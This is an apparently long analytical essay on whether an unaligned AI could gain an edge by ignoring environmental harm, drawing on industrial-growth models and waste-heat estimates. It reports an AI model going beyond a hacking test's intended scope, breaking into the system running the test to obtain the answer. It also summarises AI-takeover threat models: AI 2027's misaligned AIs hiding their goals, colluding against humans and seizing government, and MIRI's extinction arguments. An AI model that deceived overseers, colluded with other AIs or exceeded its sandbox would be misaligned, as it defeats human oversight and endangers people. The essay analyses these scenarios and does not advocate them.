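*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project. Buterin was responding to it when he argued that people's defences would improve too. In the scenario's "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, refuses to slow down because a Chinese rival is only months behind.

By late 2027, OpenBrain's AI has goals of its own and hides them. It makes itself useful to officials and generals. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028, America and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual rules. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million new robots a month. The Chinese AI is misaligned too, and the two systems secretly agree to support each other against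 humans. In 2029, they use a peace treaty as cover to introduce a shared successor, Consensus-1.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and it is "growing too fast to avoid pollution". Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides people are too much of an obstacle and kills them all, most within hours, using drones to hunt down the few survivors.

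The scenario assumes that a misaligned AI can deceive its overseers for long enough to capture the government and the armed forces. Damaging the environment doesn't help it do this. The expansion would have met resistance earlier, and it goes ahead in 2030 because the AI already controls government and media. Pollution is therefore a political risk for an unaligned AI that still needs people's permission, and such an AI might keep its factories clean for the same reason that it behaves well in tests.

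The scenario also has no aligned AI at this stage. Both superpowers' systems are misaligned and cooperate with each other, so the scenario can't show whether an AI that had to protect people would lose to one that didn't.

In an interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research, more than a year later than in the story. A delay gives people more time to catch a deceptive AI, but if they don't, events could still happen in the same order.

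### Heat and waste from runaway industry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known defenders of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They make the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their MIRI colleagues made a shorter case, independent of the book, in *The Problem* (2025), which both men reviewed.

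MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity. It could use the air, water, sunlight and other resources that people depend on. It might see people as rivals, if only because they could build a second AI with different goals. Or it might build so fast that waste products and heat made Earth uninhabitable, possibly "within a few months".

MIRI gives no calculation for that last estimate, which depends heavily on the doubling time. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy doubles about once a year in 2028 if it can't trade with humans. At that rate, industry would grow by about a fifth in three months. If it doubled every week, it would grow about 8,000-fold in the same period. MIRI recognises that physical work limits the speed of progress, so a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily develop technology 10,000 times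 faster. Starting from anything like today's industry, making the planet uninhabitable in a few months would probably require machines that copy themselves in weeks or less. It would also require enough waste heat to make the planet too hot to live on.

In this scenario too, the damage comes late. MIRI expects a superintelligent AI to win through better technology, and says the heat and waste would kill people even if the AI were too powerful to see humans as a threat. An aligned group of similar strength that was watching would have some chance of stopping the construction before the planet overheated.

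### Whether a winner would spare Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the hope that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can afford it, and the AI, too, would have to want to spare the sunlight.

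Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people could buy the sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, trade reduces the work that the stronger country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But the law doesn't imply that trading with someone is always more profitable than taking their land. People sent horses to glue factories after cars arrived because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

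The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building more tenacious systems because those make more money. His example is OpenAI's o1 model. When the target computer in a hacking test failed to start, o1 found a way into the system running the test and launched a new copy of the target that printed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show that an AI would want the Sun's entire output.

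Readers criticised the essay when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. The most serious complaint was that it covers only AI that doesn't care about people at all. Christiano has argued, and Shulman largely agrees, that a superintelligent AI might care a little, and that this might be enough because sparing Earth would take so few of its resources. Another reader thought the comparison with Arnault was unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already have. A closer comparison would be a founder whose company makes $77 a year. If Arnault took it over, expanded it until it made $170 billion a year, and the founder asked for $77 a year to avoid starving, most people would expect Arnault to agree.

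Others replied that an AI might care about humans too little to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar for human survival, but if its economy was taking the planet apart, air and food would become products that cost far more than that. It might also care about some distorted version of people, or have a slight preference for cruelty as well as kindness. Sparing Earth could also mean giving up more than the sunlight figure suggests, because extra energy early on might let the AI send out more probes and reach star systems before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range.

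Yudkowsky said he was rebutting one bad argument, that the solar system's size alone would make unaligned AI safe, and he seems right that the argument is bad. He also accepts that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive using very little energy, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more. It is still disputed whether an unaligned AI would care even slightly, and the Arnault and pension comparisons can't settle that.

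The sunlight figure matters for who wins, as well as for the disputed question of what a winner would do. Suppose aligned and unaligned AI are competing for the whole solar system and the aligned side has only 1% of the sunlight. It would give up about 0.000005% of its energy by sparing Earth's share. Even if leaving Earth's land and metals alone set it back a thousand times more, the competition would hardly change. A duty to protect Earth can be a serious handicap only while most industry is still on the planet. That is close to what Critch and Christiano disagreed about, since both thought the long-run burden of keeping people alive was tiny.

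### Damage before or after victory

| Scenario | How machines gain the upper hand | Role of habitat damage |
|---|---|---|
| Production Web | Automated firms outpace the rest until nobody can shut them down | Comes after people lose control |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Selection favours parts that promote their own growth | Makes Earth better for machines, so it helps them spread |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A hidden misaligned AI captures government and the military | Comes after the takeover, and an attack kills people first |
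| MIRI's account | Superhuman technology | Side effect of building without resistance |
| Yudkowsky's sunlight essay | The essay assumes they already have it | Side effect of taking the Sun's energy |

Only substrate-needs convergence has damage to the habitat helping to produce the victory, and there it helps machines of every kind against living things.

Of these scenarios, the Production Web is the closest to the contest between aligned and unaligned AI. Its firms pull ahead partly because they stop spending time on what people want, and a firm that didn't care about people could presumably also save money on pollution control. Critch's story doesn't depend on that saving, but the saving could add to such a firm's advantage.

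No AI in these scenarios spoils the environment as a weapon to defeat its rivals. One likely reason is that in most of them, the AI is so capable, or the economy so far beyond human control, that AI has easier ways to win. The examples of environmental damage used as a weapon are O'Keefe's unbreathable atmosphere and Byrnes's missing oxygen, both brief remarks that don't describe how it would happen. An unaligned group roughly equal to its rivals would have more reason to try this, but its rivals could retaliate while it did so.

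## Growth estimates with and without care for the environment

Ignoring environmental damage would help an unaligned group most if it made the group's industry grow faster year after year. Economists have found that pollution rules cost factories little today. The effect could be much larger in a fully automated economy, which one researcher estimates could grow faster with fossil fuels than without them, though cheaper solar power could close the gap.

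### What pollution rules cost today

The US Clean Air Act makes these costs fairly easy to measure because it treats similar factories differently. Every year, the government decides which counties meet its air quality standards, and factories that emit a pollutant face much stricter rules in counties that fail the standard for that pollutant. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) uses nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records from 1972 to 1993 to compare factories under the stricter rules with those that weren't. Polluting factories under the stricter rules produced about 2.6% less from the same labour, equipment and materials. Equipment that cleans a factory's exhaust counts as part of its capital but adds nothing to the factory's output.

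The three economists thought their estimate of 2.6% was too low. They had measured output by revenue, which would hide part of the loss if regulated plants raised their prices, and their comparison left out plants that had shut down. After correcting for both, they estimated a loss of 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year across American manufacturing.

Curtis, Miao and colleagues used a different method and found that the Act had a similar-sized effect, equivalent to a 5% cut in the productivity of regulated areas. Losses seem to have been greater at coal power stations, where Lewis and Severnini (2021) found them to be large and lasting. Researchers would badly underestimate these losses without records from well before the Act, because utilities prepared for it in advance.

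*The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on the U.S. Economy* (Ferris, Garbaccio and colleagues, 2017) reports that productivity rose at oil refineries around Los Angeles between 1987 and 1992 despite strict rules and high pollution-control costs, while it fell at refineries elsewhere. The review concludes that most statistical studies found regulation had little or no effect on an industry's productivity.

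In *Environmental Regulation and U.S. Economic Growth*, Jorgenson and Wilcoxen (1990) used a model of 35 industries to estimate that pollution rules lowered the economy's long-run output by about 2.6%. Between 1973 and 1985, when the economy grew by 2.5% a year, the rules slowed growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Over twelve years, that adds up to 2.4%, nearly the whole long-run loss. This suggests that the economy was mostly moving to a slightly lower level of output, after which it could grow as fast as before. In *The Economic Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, Jorgenson and Wilcoxen (1993) estimated that the next round of rules would cost a further 0.6% of output.

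Even if the slowdown had been permanent, a group free of the rules would have needed about 2,300 years to grow from 1% to half of the economy.

These studies count only costs. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2011 government report that estimated the 1990 rules would prevent 230,000 early deaths. Aldy (2020) thinks the Act's total costs and benefits cannot yet be compared. An aligned AI would value those lives for their own sake, but healthier people would help it compete only while they did some of its work.

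The Act also required much less than an aligned AI might have to do. It made factories clean up their exhaust but let them keep burning coal and oil. If industry grew a thousandfold, filters probably wouldn't keep the planet livable, and the aligned side might have to give up fossil fuels altogether.

### Machines that build machines

An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) divide it into three stages, which also appear in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so output rises but the number of workers still limits it. In the second, robots and factories can build more robots and factories. In the third, machines make things with atomic precision.

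An unaligned AI that ruined the biosphere during the first stage would lose its own workforce. It could begin to benefit from doing so only in the second stage, which Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to model. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts, examines how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work but technology otherwise stayed the same.

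He starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The American tables for 2017 show, for example, how much steel and electricity go into a dollar's worth of trucks. He adds data on the buildings and equipment that each of 398 industries needs and how quickly they wear out. He then replaces human workers with robots and computers, which become two more industries. Finally, he assumes that people consume nothing, so all output goes into replacing old capital and building more.

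Let x be a list of how much each industry produces. The economy can grow at a rate g if

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where A gives the materials that each industry uses up, D the capital it has to replace each year, and B the capital it needs for each unit of output. The highest g that works is the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The solution also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest.

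Suppose that in a single industry, $100 worth of machines makes $90 worth of new machines a year. If production uses up $20 worth of the new machines and another $10 worth replaces machines that have worn out, $60 worth is left for expansion, and the industry grows at 0.6 a year. At a continuous growth rate of g a year, output doubles in 0.69/g years, which is about 14 months in this case.

Binder finds that if labour were free, American industry could grow at 0.61 a year with its present working hours and at 0.85 if factories ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. Including the cost of robots and computers lowers the round-the-clock rate only to 0.79. A $30,000 robot that works nearly all the time does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

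Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would be useless without more people to work in them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter article about the same work, notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most investment replaces worn-out capital. Robots would remove the limit set by the number of workers, so nearly all output could go into expansion.

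A real economy would grow more slowly than these rates. Binder allows for construction delays, poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels, which together lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59. If people also consumed part of the output, the economy might double every 2.2 years. Fast growth would take several years to begin, because the fastest-growing economy consists largely of construction and heavy industry. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output today to about 17%. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from today's level, and another two to double again.

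### Fossil fuels against solar power

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that an automated economy with today's mix of energy could grow at up to 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. If it ran on electricity from solar panels, the ceiling would be 0.48, and it would double in about 17 months. (The fossil figure is higher than his earlier 0.79 because he leaves out capital that exists only to serve human workers.)

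Solar power is slower because solar farms take so much equipment to build. Binder calculates that, with current methods, a solar industry needs about 1.6 years to generate the electricity used to reproduce itself, including what its suppliers use. The equivalent figure is about a month for today's power stations and six weeks for oil and gas wells.

Suppose an unaligned group starts with 1% of the world's industry and burns fossil fuels, while the aligned side has 99% and uses only solar. If both grow at their ceilings, the gap between them closes at 1.15 − 0.48 = 0.67 a year. They are equal after

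ln(99) / 0.67 ≈ 6.9 years.

By then, the unaligned group's industry would be about 27 times as large as the whole world's is today. A year later, it would be twice as large as its rival's. According to Forethought's podcast episode, an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

The result depends mostly on how much slower the careful side grows:

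| What the careful side does | Careless side's growth rate | Careful side's growth rate | Years from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up 2% of its growth rate | 1.15 | 1.13 | 200 |
| Gives up 5% of its growth rate | 1.15 | 1.09 | 80 |
| Uses solar, with Binder's later ceilings | 1.15 | 0.48 | 6.9 |
| Uses solar and batteries, with his earlier estimates | 0.79 | 0.45 | 13.5 |
| The same, but the careless side's oil and gas cost five times as much | 0.58 | 0.45 | 35 |

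The first two rows are close to the measured costs of the Clean Air Act. In an economy that reinvests everything, a permanent loss of productivity also permanently slows growth, because having fewer machines this year means building fewer next year. A 2% loss of output would therefore cut the growth rate by roughly 2%, or somewhat more, since old machines need replacing. Even so, the majority would have around two centuries to respond.

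The last two rows use the figures from Part 1, where the gap is smaller. Binder's solar estimate there includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a commenter that this was not nearly enough. More storage would slow the careful side further. Nuclear power might do slightly better than solar, with a ceiling of 0.50.

All of these calculations assume that an economy's size doesn't affect its growth rate. In the Forethought model described earlier, the larger of two economies with the same technology grows faster, which would help the aligned side.

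### Running out of fuel

The seven-year race would also use an enormous amount of fuel. The world now burns fossil fuels containing roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and the reserves in Binder's table contain about 1,000 billion tonnes. If the unaligned group starts with 1% of today's use and burns more in proportion to its growth, then after t years it has burned

(0.1 / 1.15) × (e^(1.15t) − 1)

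billion tonnes. This comes to about 230 billion tonnes when the two sides are level, and the reserves run out after about eight years. At that point, the group has about 70% of the world's industry, well short of the 99% needed for complete dominance. Binder's table also lists at least 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon in less certain or less accessible deposits. Burning 7,500 billion tonnes would take the group to about 88%.

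Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that the remaining oil could supply the energy to build only about twice the world's present capital stock. The unaligned group would reach that size after four or five years, with less than a fifth of the world's industry. It could make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as a few plants already do, or run its vehicles on electricity. Either would take more equipment, so the group probably couldn't keep growing at 1.15.

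The group would also have to obtain the fuel. If it had 1% of the world's reserves, in line with its share of industry, it would run out after about four years, when it had roughly 14% of the world's industry. To match the aligned majority's industry, it would need nearly a quarter of all reserves. The majority could refuse to sell them, and if the group tried to take them by force, it would be fighting a much larger opponent.

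The aligned majority could also copy the strategy for a while. If it burned fossil fuels for two years before switching to solar, the two sides would together use about 80 billion tonnes of carbon in that time, equivalent to eight years of today's emissions. The majority would keep its 99% share of the world's industry for those two years, and the unaligned group would have only about 37% by the time it exhausted the remaining reserves. Burning more fuel would add to global warming, so the majority could copy its rival only for as long as its people could tolerate the damage. But it would need to do so only until the fuel was running out.

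### Solar power that pays for itself in days

Binder thinks solar power could become far quicker to build. The *energy payback time* of a solar panel is the time the panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Today's large solar farms have a payback time of about a year.

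Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would be wasteful, because a panel would only have to last long enough to help build its successors. Binder designs a system to last a year. It uses very thin solar cells protected by plastic film and moisture barriers, along with batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. If making materials took roughly as much energy as it does today, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. If manufacturing used only the thermodynamic minimum, this would take about three days.

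An economy couldn't double this fast, because the aluminium smelters, chip plants and other factories behind the panels also take energy to build. Binder accounts for them by calculating how long each factory has to run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 16 days and a plant making silicon power devices about 150. Once the factories and the delays in building them are included, energy production could double in about 16 days. In all four of his designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every delivery in the supply chain takes up to twelve days.

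Nobody has built such a system. It uses a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and Binder relied on AI to help design the equipment and estimate the size of the factories. He allows for decades of engineering advances, which an AI economy might or might not make quickly. But the estimate could be far too optimistic and still affect the race. Even a payback time of 100 days would be less than a fifth of the 1.6 years on which the solar ceiling of 0.48 is based.

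Energy would then no longer hold the economy back. If energy were free and all other technology stayed the same, Binder estimates that the growth ceiling would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5. A solar economy with very short payback times could get close to that, so it would outgrow a rival that kept today's fossil technology. The rival could improve its fossil technology until its payback time also fell to days or weeks. But with a doubling time of 16 days, even a group that started at 1% of today's fuel use would burn all known reserves in about nine months.

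Other industries could still slow growth. Binder points out that robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than solar panels and are harder to analyse from basic physics. But those limits would apply to both sides, so they give a careless group no obvious advantage. The aligned side could copy a better solar panel design as easily as a better investment, in line with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

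### Competing for land

Once solar power is this cheap, growth depends on having space for solar panels. Binder estimates that covering all the land on Earth with them would supply about 6 petawatts (6,000 trillion watts), more than 300 times the power the world uses now. Reaching that level would take a little over eight doublings, which is more than eight years if energy production doubled every year, but about four and a half months if it doubled every 16 days.

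Some materials would run short first. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would support only about 100 trillion watts of this design, and tin would run short at around 1,000 trillion. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could avoid caesium. Copper would start to run out only when panels covered most of the land.

Sparing land for food and ecosystems would handicap the aligned side, but the handicap wouldn't compound. Suppose the aligned side holds 99% of the land and leaves half of it uncovered. Its energy supply is then 49.5 times its rival's instead of 99 times, a difference of one doubling.

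This could still decide a close contest. If the aligned side leaves half its land uncovered, a rival that covers everything needs only a third of the world's land to match it. A group with 1% would first have to take land from others or expand somewhere unclaimed, such as the open ocean. Speed would help it in unclaimed areas, because whoever builds first could end up in control. Taking land that others hold would be an act of war, and we can't tell from growth estimates who would win.

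A fossil-fuelled group would harm people through its emissions, while a solar-powered one would do so mainly by replacing fields and forests with panels. Both would also change the climate, which limits how far either side could expand while people still lived outdoors.

### Whether restraint would last

Even if nearly everyone wanted to protect the environment, they might stop doing so while others got richer. In his article, Binder argues that competition would make it very hard to stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from trying, and Binder thinks the temptation would never go away and someone would give in.

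Pollution rules drive factories away. One study in the review by Ferris and colleagues found that counties under strict ozone rules attracted 26–45% fewer new plants in four polluting industries between 1967 and 1992. The rules survived because Congress had set them for the whole country, so a factory could move to a cleaner county but couldn't escape the law without going abroad. No authority could set such rules for the whole world, although a coalition with 99% of global industry might come close.

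Binder's argument is also about refusing automation altogether, which means giving up almost all of the growth. Growing cleanly would sacrifice much less. If two countries started level and one grew at 1.15 while the other grew at 0.48, the first would be nearly four times as large after two years. Any government would find it very hard to accept falling that far behind. If clean production reduced the growth rate by 2%, from 1.15 to about 1.13, the gap after two years would be only about 5%, and an agreement would have a much better chance. Fast solar power would remove most of the temptation to burn fossil fuels, but there would still be a temptation to build on protected land.

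An unaligned AI wouldn't honour an agreement just because people would die without it. The majority would have to enforce the agreement, and would probably notice a violation early, because to catch up by burning fossil fuels, the group would have to build factories, mines and power stations many times larger than all those on Earth today.

Looking after people could cost the aligned side more than clean energy does. Binder compares two countries that start at the same size and can both grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output after two years. Keeping people at their present standard of living would take a much smaller share of output in the long run, as Christiano told Critch. After the economy had doubled five times, today's consumption would take only about 2.5% of output. Sheltering people from a ruined environment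 would be an extra expense, and it could come early, when the economy was still small.

### Doubts about explosive growth

Most economists doubt that anything like this will happen. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add only about 1% to American output over a decade. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. He accepts that full automation may never happen, but says that whether it does is a question about technology, and that if it does, economics gives little reason to expect slow growth. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth, even if machines did no research.

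*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, takes a more cautious view. It defines explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. Binder's solar ceiling of 0.48 equals about 62% a year, so even his slower economy would easily qualify. The review concludes that nobody should be highly confident of such growth, partly because the models that predict it have only worked under much more ordinary conditions. Similarly, a reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

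Input-output tables show how fast factories could physically reproduce themselves if robots could do every job in them. They can't show when such robots will exist, or whether anyone will let them build without limit.

One commenter on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs. In his article, he goes further and says that making robots and chips ten times as expensive wouldn't significantly affect growth. But in his own table, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 if robots cost ten times as much and replacing workers takes ten times as much computing. Switching to solar would reduce growth by about the same amount.

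Another commenter argued that as long as people are in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things. Others answered that governments might want unlimited weapons or use the machines to remake the world. If he is right, there is a further asymmetry, because an aligned AI might stop expanding once its people had enough, while an unaligned one would carry on. The aligned side could avoid this by building up flexible influence for later, but only if it saw the need.

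The most important objection for habitat asymmetry concerns tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" will restrain growth. If production needs many steps, the slowest one limits total output, however fast the others become. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks.

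That may be enough for an economic boom, but it isn't enough for a small group to overtake the world. To go from 1% to half in the fossil-fuel race, the unaligned group's industry has to grow about 2,700-fold. If people still did one task in 20, its existing workers could produce 20 times as much, but it would still need about 130 times as many workers. A group that began with 1% of the world's workers would therefore need more people than the world employs, and it would have to keep them alive.

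## How much industry it takes to make Earth uninhabitable

Growing industry could overheat the planet, change its air or cover the land that feeds people. How soon this could happen depends on how fast industry doubles. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automating physical work, tentatively estimates that industry would double in about a year with plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology. Binder reaches a similar figure for a fully automated economy. Binder's most ambitious solar design would double energy production every 16 days. A doubling time of one year is therefore a moderate assumption for an industrial explosion, and 16 days is an extreme one.

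### Waste heat

*Waste heat* is the heat into which nearly all used energy finally turns, and which Earth must radiate into space. The warming it causes is roughly

ΔT = λ × P / A,

where P is the heat released per second, A is Earth's surface area (510 trillion square metres) and λ is the climate sensitivity, the warming that each extra watt per square metre eventually causes.

People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, a hundred times as much, and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. That is about 0.75°C of warming for each extra watt per square metre. If industry released 6 petawatts of heat, equal to the power that solar panels on all the world's land could supply, it would add about 12 watts per square metre and eventually warm the planet by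 about 9°C.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used a simpler model to ask how long a technological civilisation can keep growing on one planet. They balance absorbed sunlight and waste heat against the heat that the planet radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. This gives

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − a)S))^(1/4) − 1].

T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, a is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3) and S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). For waste heat of 12 watts per square metre, the formula gives only 3.5°C of warming. It leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice and the extra water vapour in warmer air, and Balbi and Lingam say it probably underestimates the warming. As a check, they applied it to heavily industrialised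 regions in 2100 and got 0.36°C, where detailed climate simulations had given 0.44–0.54°C.

The danger levels come from earlier research. Rapid warming of 6°C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. Warming of 12°C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals, and at 42°C of warming the planet could start losing its oceans to space. If energy use grew by 1% a year, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable less than 1,000 years after its industrial growth began.

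The table shows when industry would release enough heat for each level, starting from today's 20 terawatts. The upper figures come from Balbi and Lingam's formula. The lower ones use a λ of 0.75, which is too rough for the most extreme warming.

| Eventual warming | Heat needed (petawatts) | Growing 2% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 4–10 | 270–320 years | 8–9 years | 4–5 months |
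| 12°C | 8–22 | 300–350 years | 9–10 years | about 5 months |
| 42°C | up to 88 | up to 420 years | up to 12 years | up to 6 months |
| 85°C (oceans boil) | up to 220 | up to 470 years | up to 13 years | up to 7 months |

Greater efficiency wouldn't delay this for long. If industry released a tenth as much heat for the same output, its output could double just over three more times before it released the same amount of heat. At one doubling a year, that would take about three years.

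### Why solar power adds less heat

Sunlight already warms the ground, so a solar panel adds only the heat from the light it absorbs beyond what the ground would have absorbed.

Suppose a square metre of pale ground receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight and reflects a quarter of it. A dark panel that reflects only a tenth absorbs an extra 30 watts. If the panel turns a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, it supplies 40 watts, so each watt of electricity adds about 0.75 watts of heat. A typical coal plant gives off two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, according to *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025). The electricity also becomes heat when it is used, so each watt from coal adds about 3 watts of heat. Panels over dark forest or open sea might add almost no heat.

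Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel, which absorbed all the light and turned it all into power, would add about 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power. Real panels add more. If all 6 petawatts came from panels on pale ground like that in the example, they would add about 9 watts per square metre, more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Solar power generated in orbit and beamed down would lose all of this advantage, because most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth.

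### Forecasts of boiling oceans

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100°C in about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year, but in 67 years if it grew by 15%. AI's electricity use has grown by 15% a year over the past five years. The 67-year estimate applies that rate to all human energy use, but AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's energy use grew by 15% a year, starting from roughly 50 gigawatts, reaching 100°C would take about a century.

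Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, gives an even shorter time. He assumes that superhuman AI raises economic growth to 35% a year and finds that the oceans would boil in about 26 years. The figure should be about 30 years, because he divides by 35% even though he assumes that energy use grows only nine-tenths as fast as the economy, or 31.5% a year. Both forecasts assume, rather than show, that growth continues at a constant rate until the oceans boil.

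In Curtis and Lugauer's model, rising temperatures reduce output and slow growth. If the heat released per unit of output never falls, losses reach 1.5% of output in 2100 and more than 99% in 2500. If it falls faster than other technology improves, there is no warming. Their main scenario has 1–2°C of warming by 2100, which looks too high. It assumes that energy use grows by 1.5% a year, so energy use would only about triple by then, and either formula gives roughly 0.1°C or less of warming for that increase. The model also assumes that heat harms production much as it does today, but a fully automated economy might keep growing at temperatures that had already driven people indoors.

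Industry on Earth could overheat the planet with waste heat alone only if it had fusion, much better fission reactors or a vast area of solar panels. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that all known coal, oil, gas and uranium contain about 640,000 exajoules of energy, which an industry releasing 10 petawatts would use up in two years. At that rate, ordinary reactors would exhaust the uranium in about a week, although more efficient reactors and uranium from seawater could make the supply last far longer. Fusion using deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater, could supply 10 petawatts for about 50 million years. Until industry had one of these energy sources, carbon dioxide would be a greater danger than waste heat.

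### The 6.5-year countdown

Two papers on the thermodynamics of AI suggest a much shorter deadline. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that Earth's ability to shed heat will become the main limit on AI, rather than data or money. They think AI could reduce waste heat at first, for instance by planning better shipping routes, but that an automated economy might then use the savings to expand. Their argument depends on how much heat Earth can take before ecosystems collapse, but they don't give a figure. They also call solar power thermally safe, which overlooks the extra sunlight that dark panels absorb.

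Their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), does give a number. Zhu and Zhu estimate that warming the planet by 1°C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, most of which goes into the upper ocean. They say that Earth is 0.3°C below the 1.5°C threshold, which leaves room for about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth is gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so

1.42 × 10²³ / 2.19 × 10²² ≈ 6.5 years.

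The division is right, but it has almost no bearing on AI. Zhu and Zhu describe the yearly heat gain as waste heat that Earth has not shed, although they accept that carbon emissions are the main cause. All human energy use releases only about 3% as much heat, and AI accounts for a tiny part of that. In their scenario of unrestrained AI growth, the time falls to four or five years. That would require AI to release heat at an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over that period, roughly 10 to 20 times all human energy use today. They also assume that ecosystems collapse irreversibly at 1.5°C, whereas the research that Balbi and Lingam rely on puts a worldwide collapse of biodiversity nearer 6°C.

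Their figure for the ocean is more useful because it shows how long the planet would take to warm. If industry grew to 22 petawatts and then stopped growing, the average temperature would rise by about 1.5°C in the first year and take at least a decade to rise by 12°C. Land would warm faster than the sea, so people in hot, humid regions would suffer first.

Making Earth uninhabitable with industrial heat within a few months, as MIRI suggests could happen, looks very demanding. Even if only the top 70 metres of the ocean warmed, a 12°C rise in three months would take about 160 petawatts, which is more than all the sunlight Earth absorbs and about 8,000 times the world's present energy use.

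### Moving industry off Earth

Carl Shulman thinks heat would be the hardest limit on Earth's industry to engineer around. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he estimates that an automated economy could eventually double its energy supply every month. At that rate, the supply would grow from 20 terawatts to 10 petawatts in about nine months.

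He suggests that Earth could support about a million watts per person, or 8 petawatts in total. That budget may be too generous for people living outdoors. Even if solar panels turned 45% of sunlight into electricity, generating 8 petawatts from panels on pale ground would add about 5 watts of heat per square metre, slightly more than doubling carbon dioxide would.

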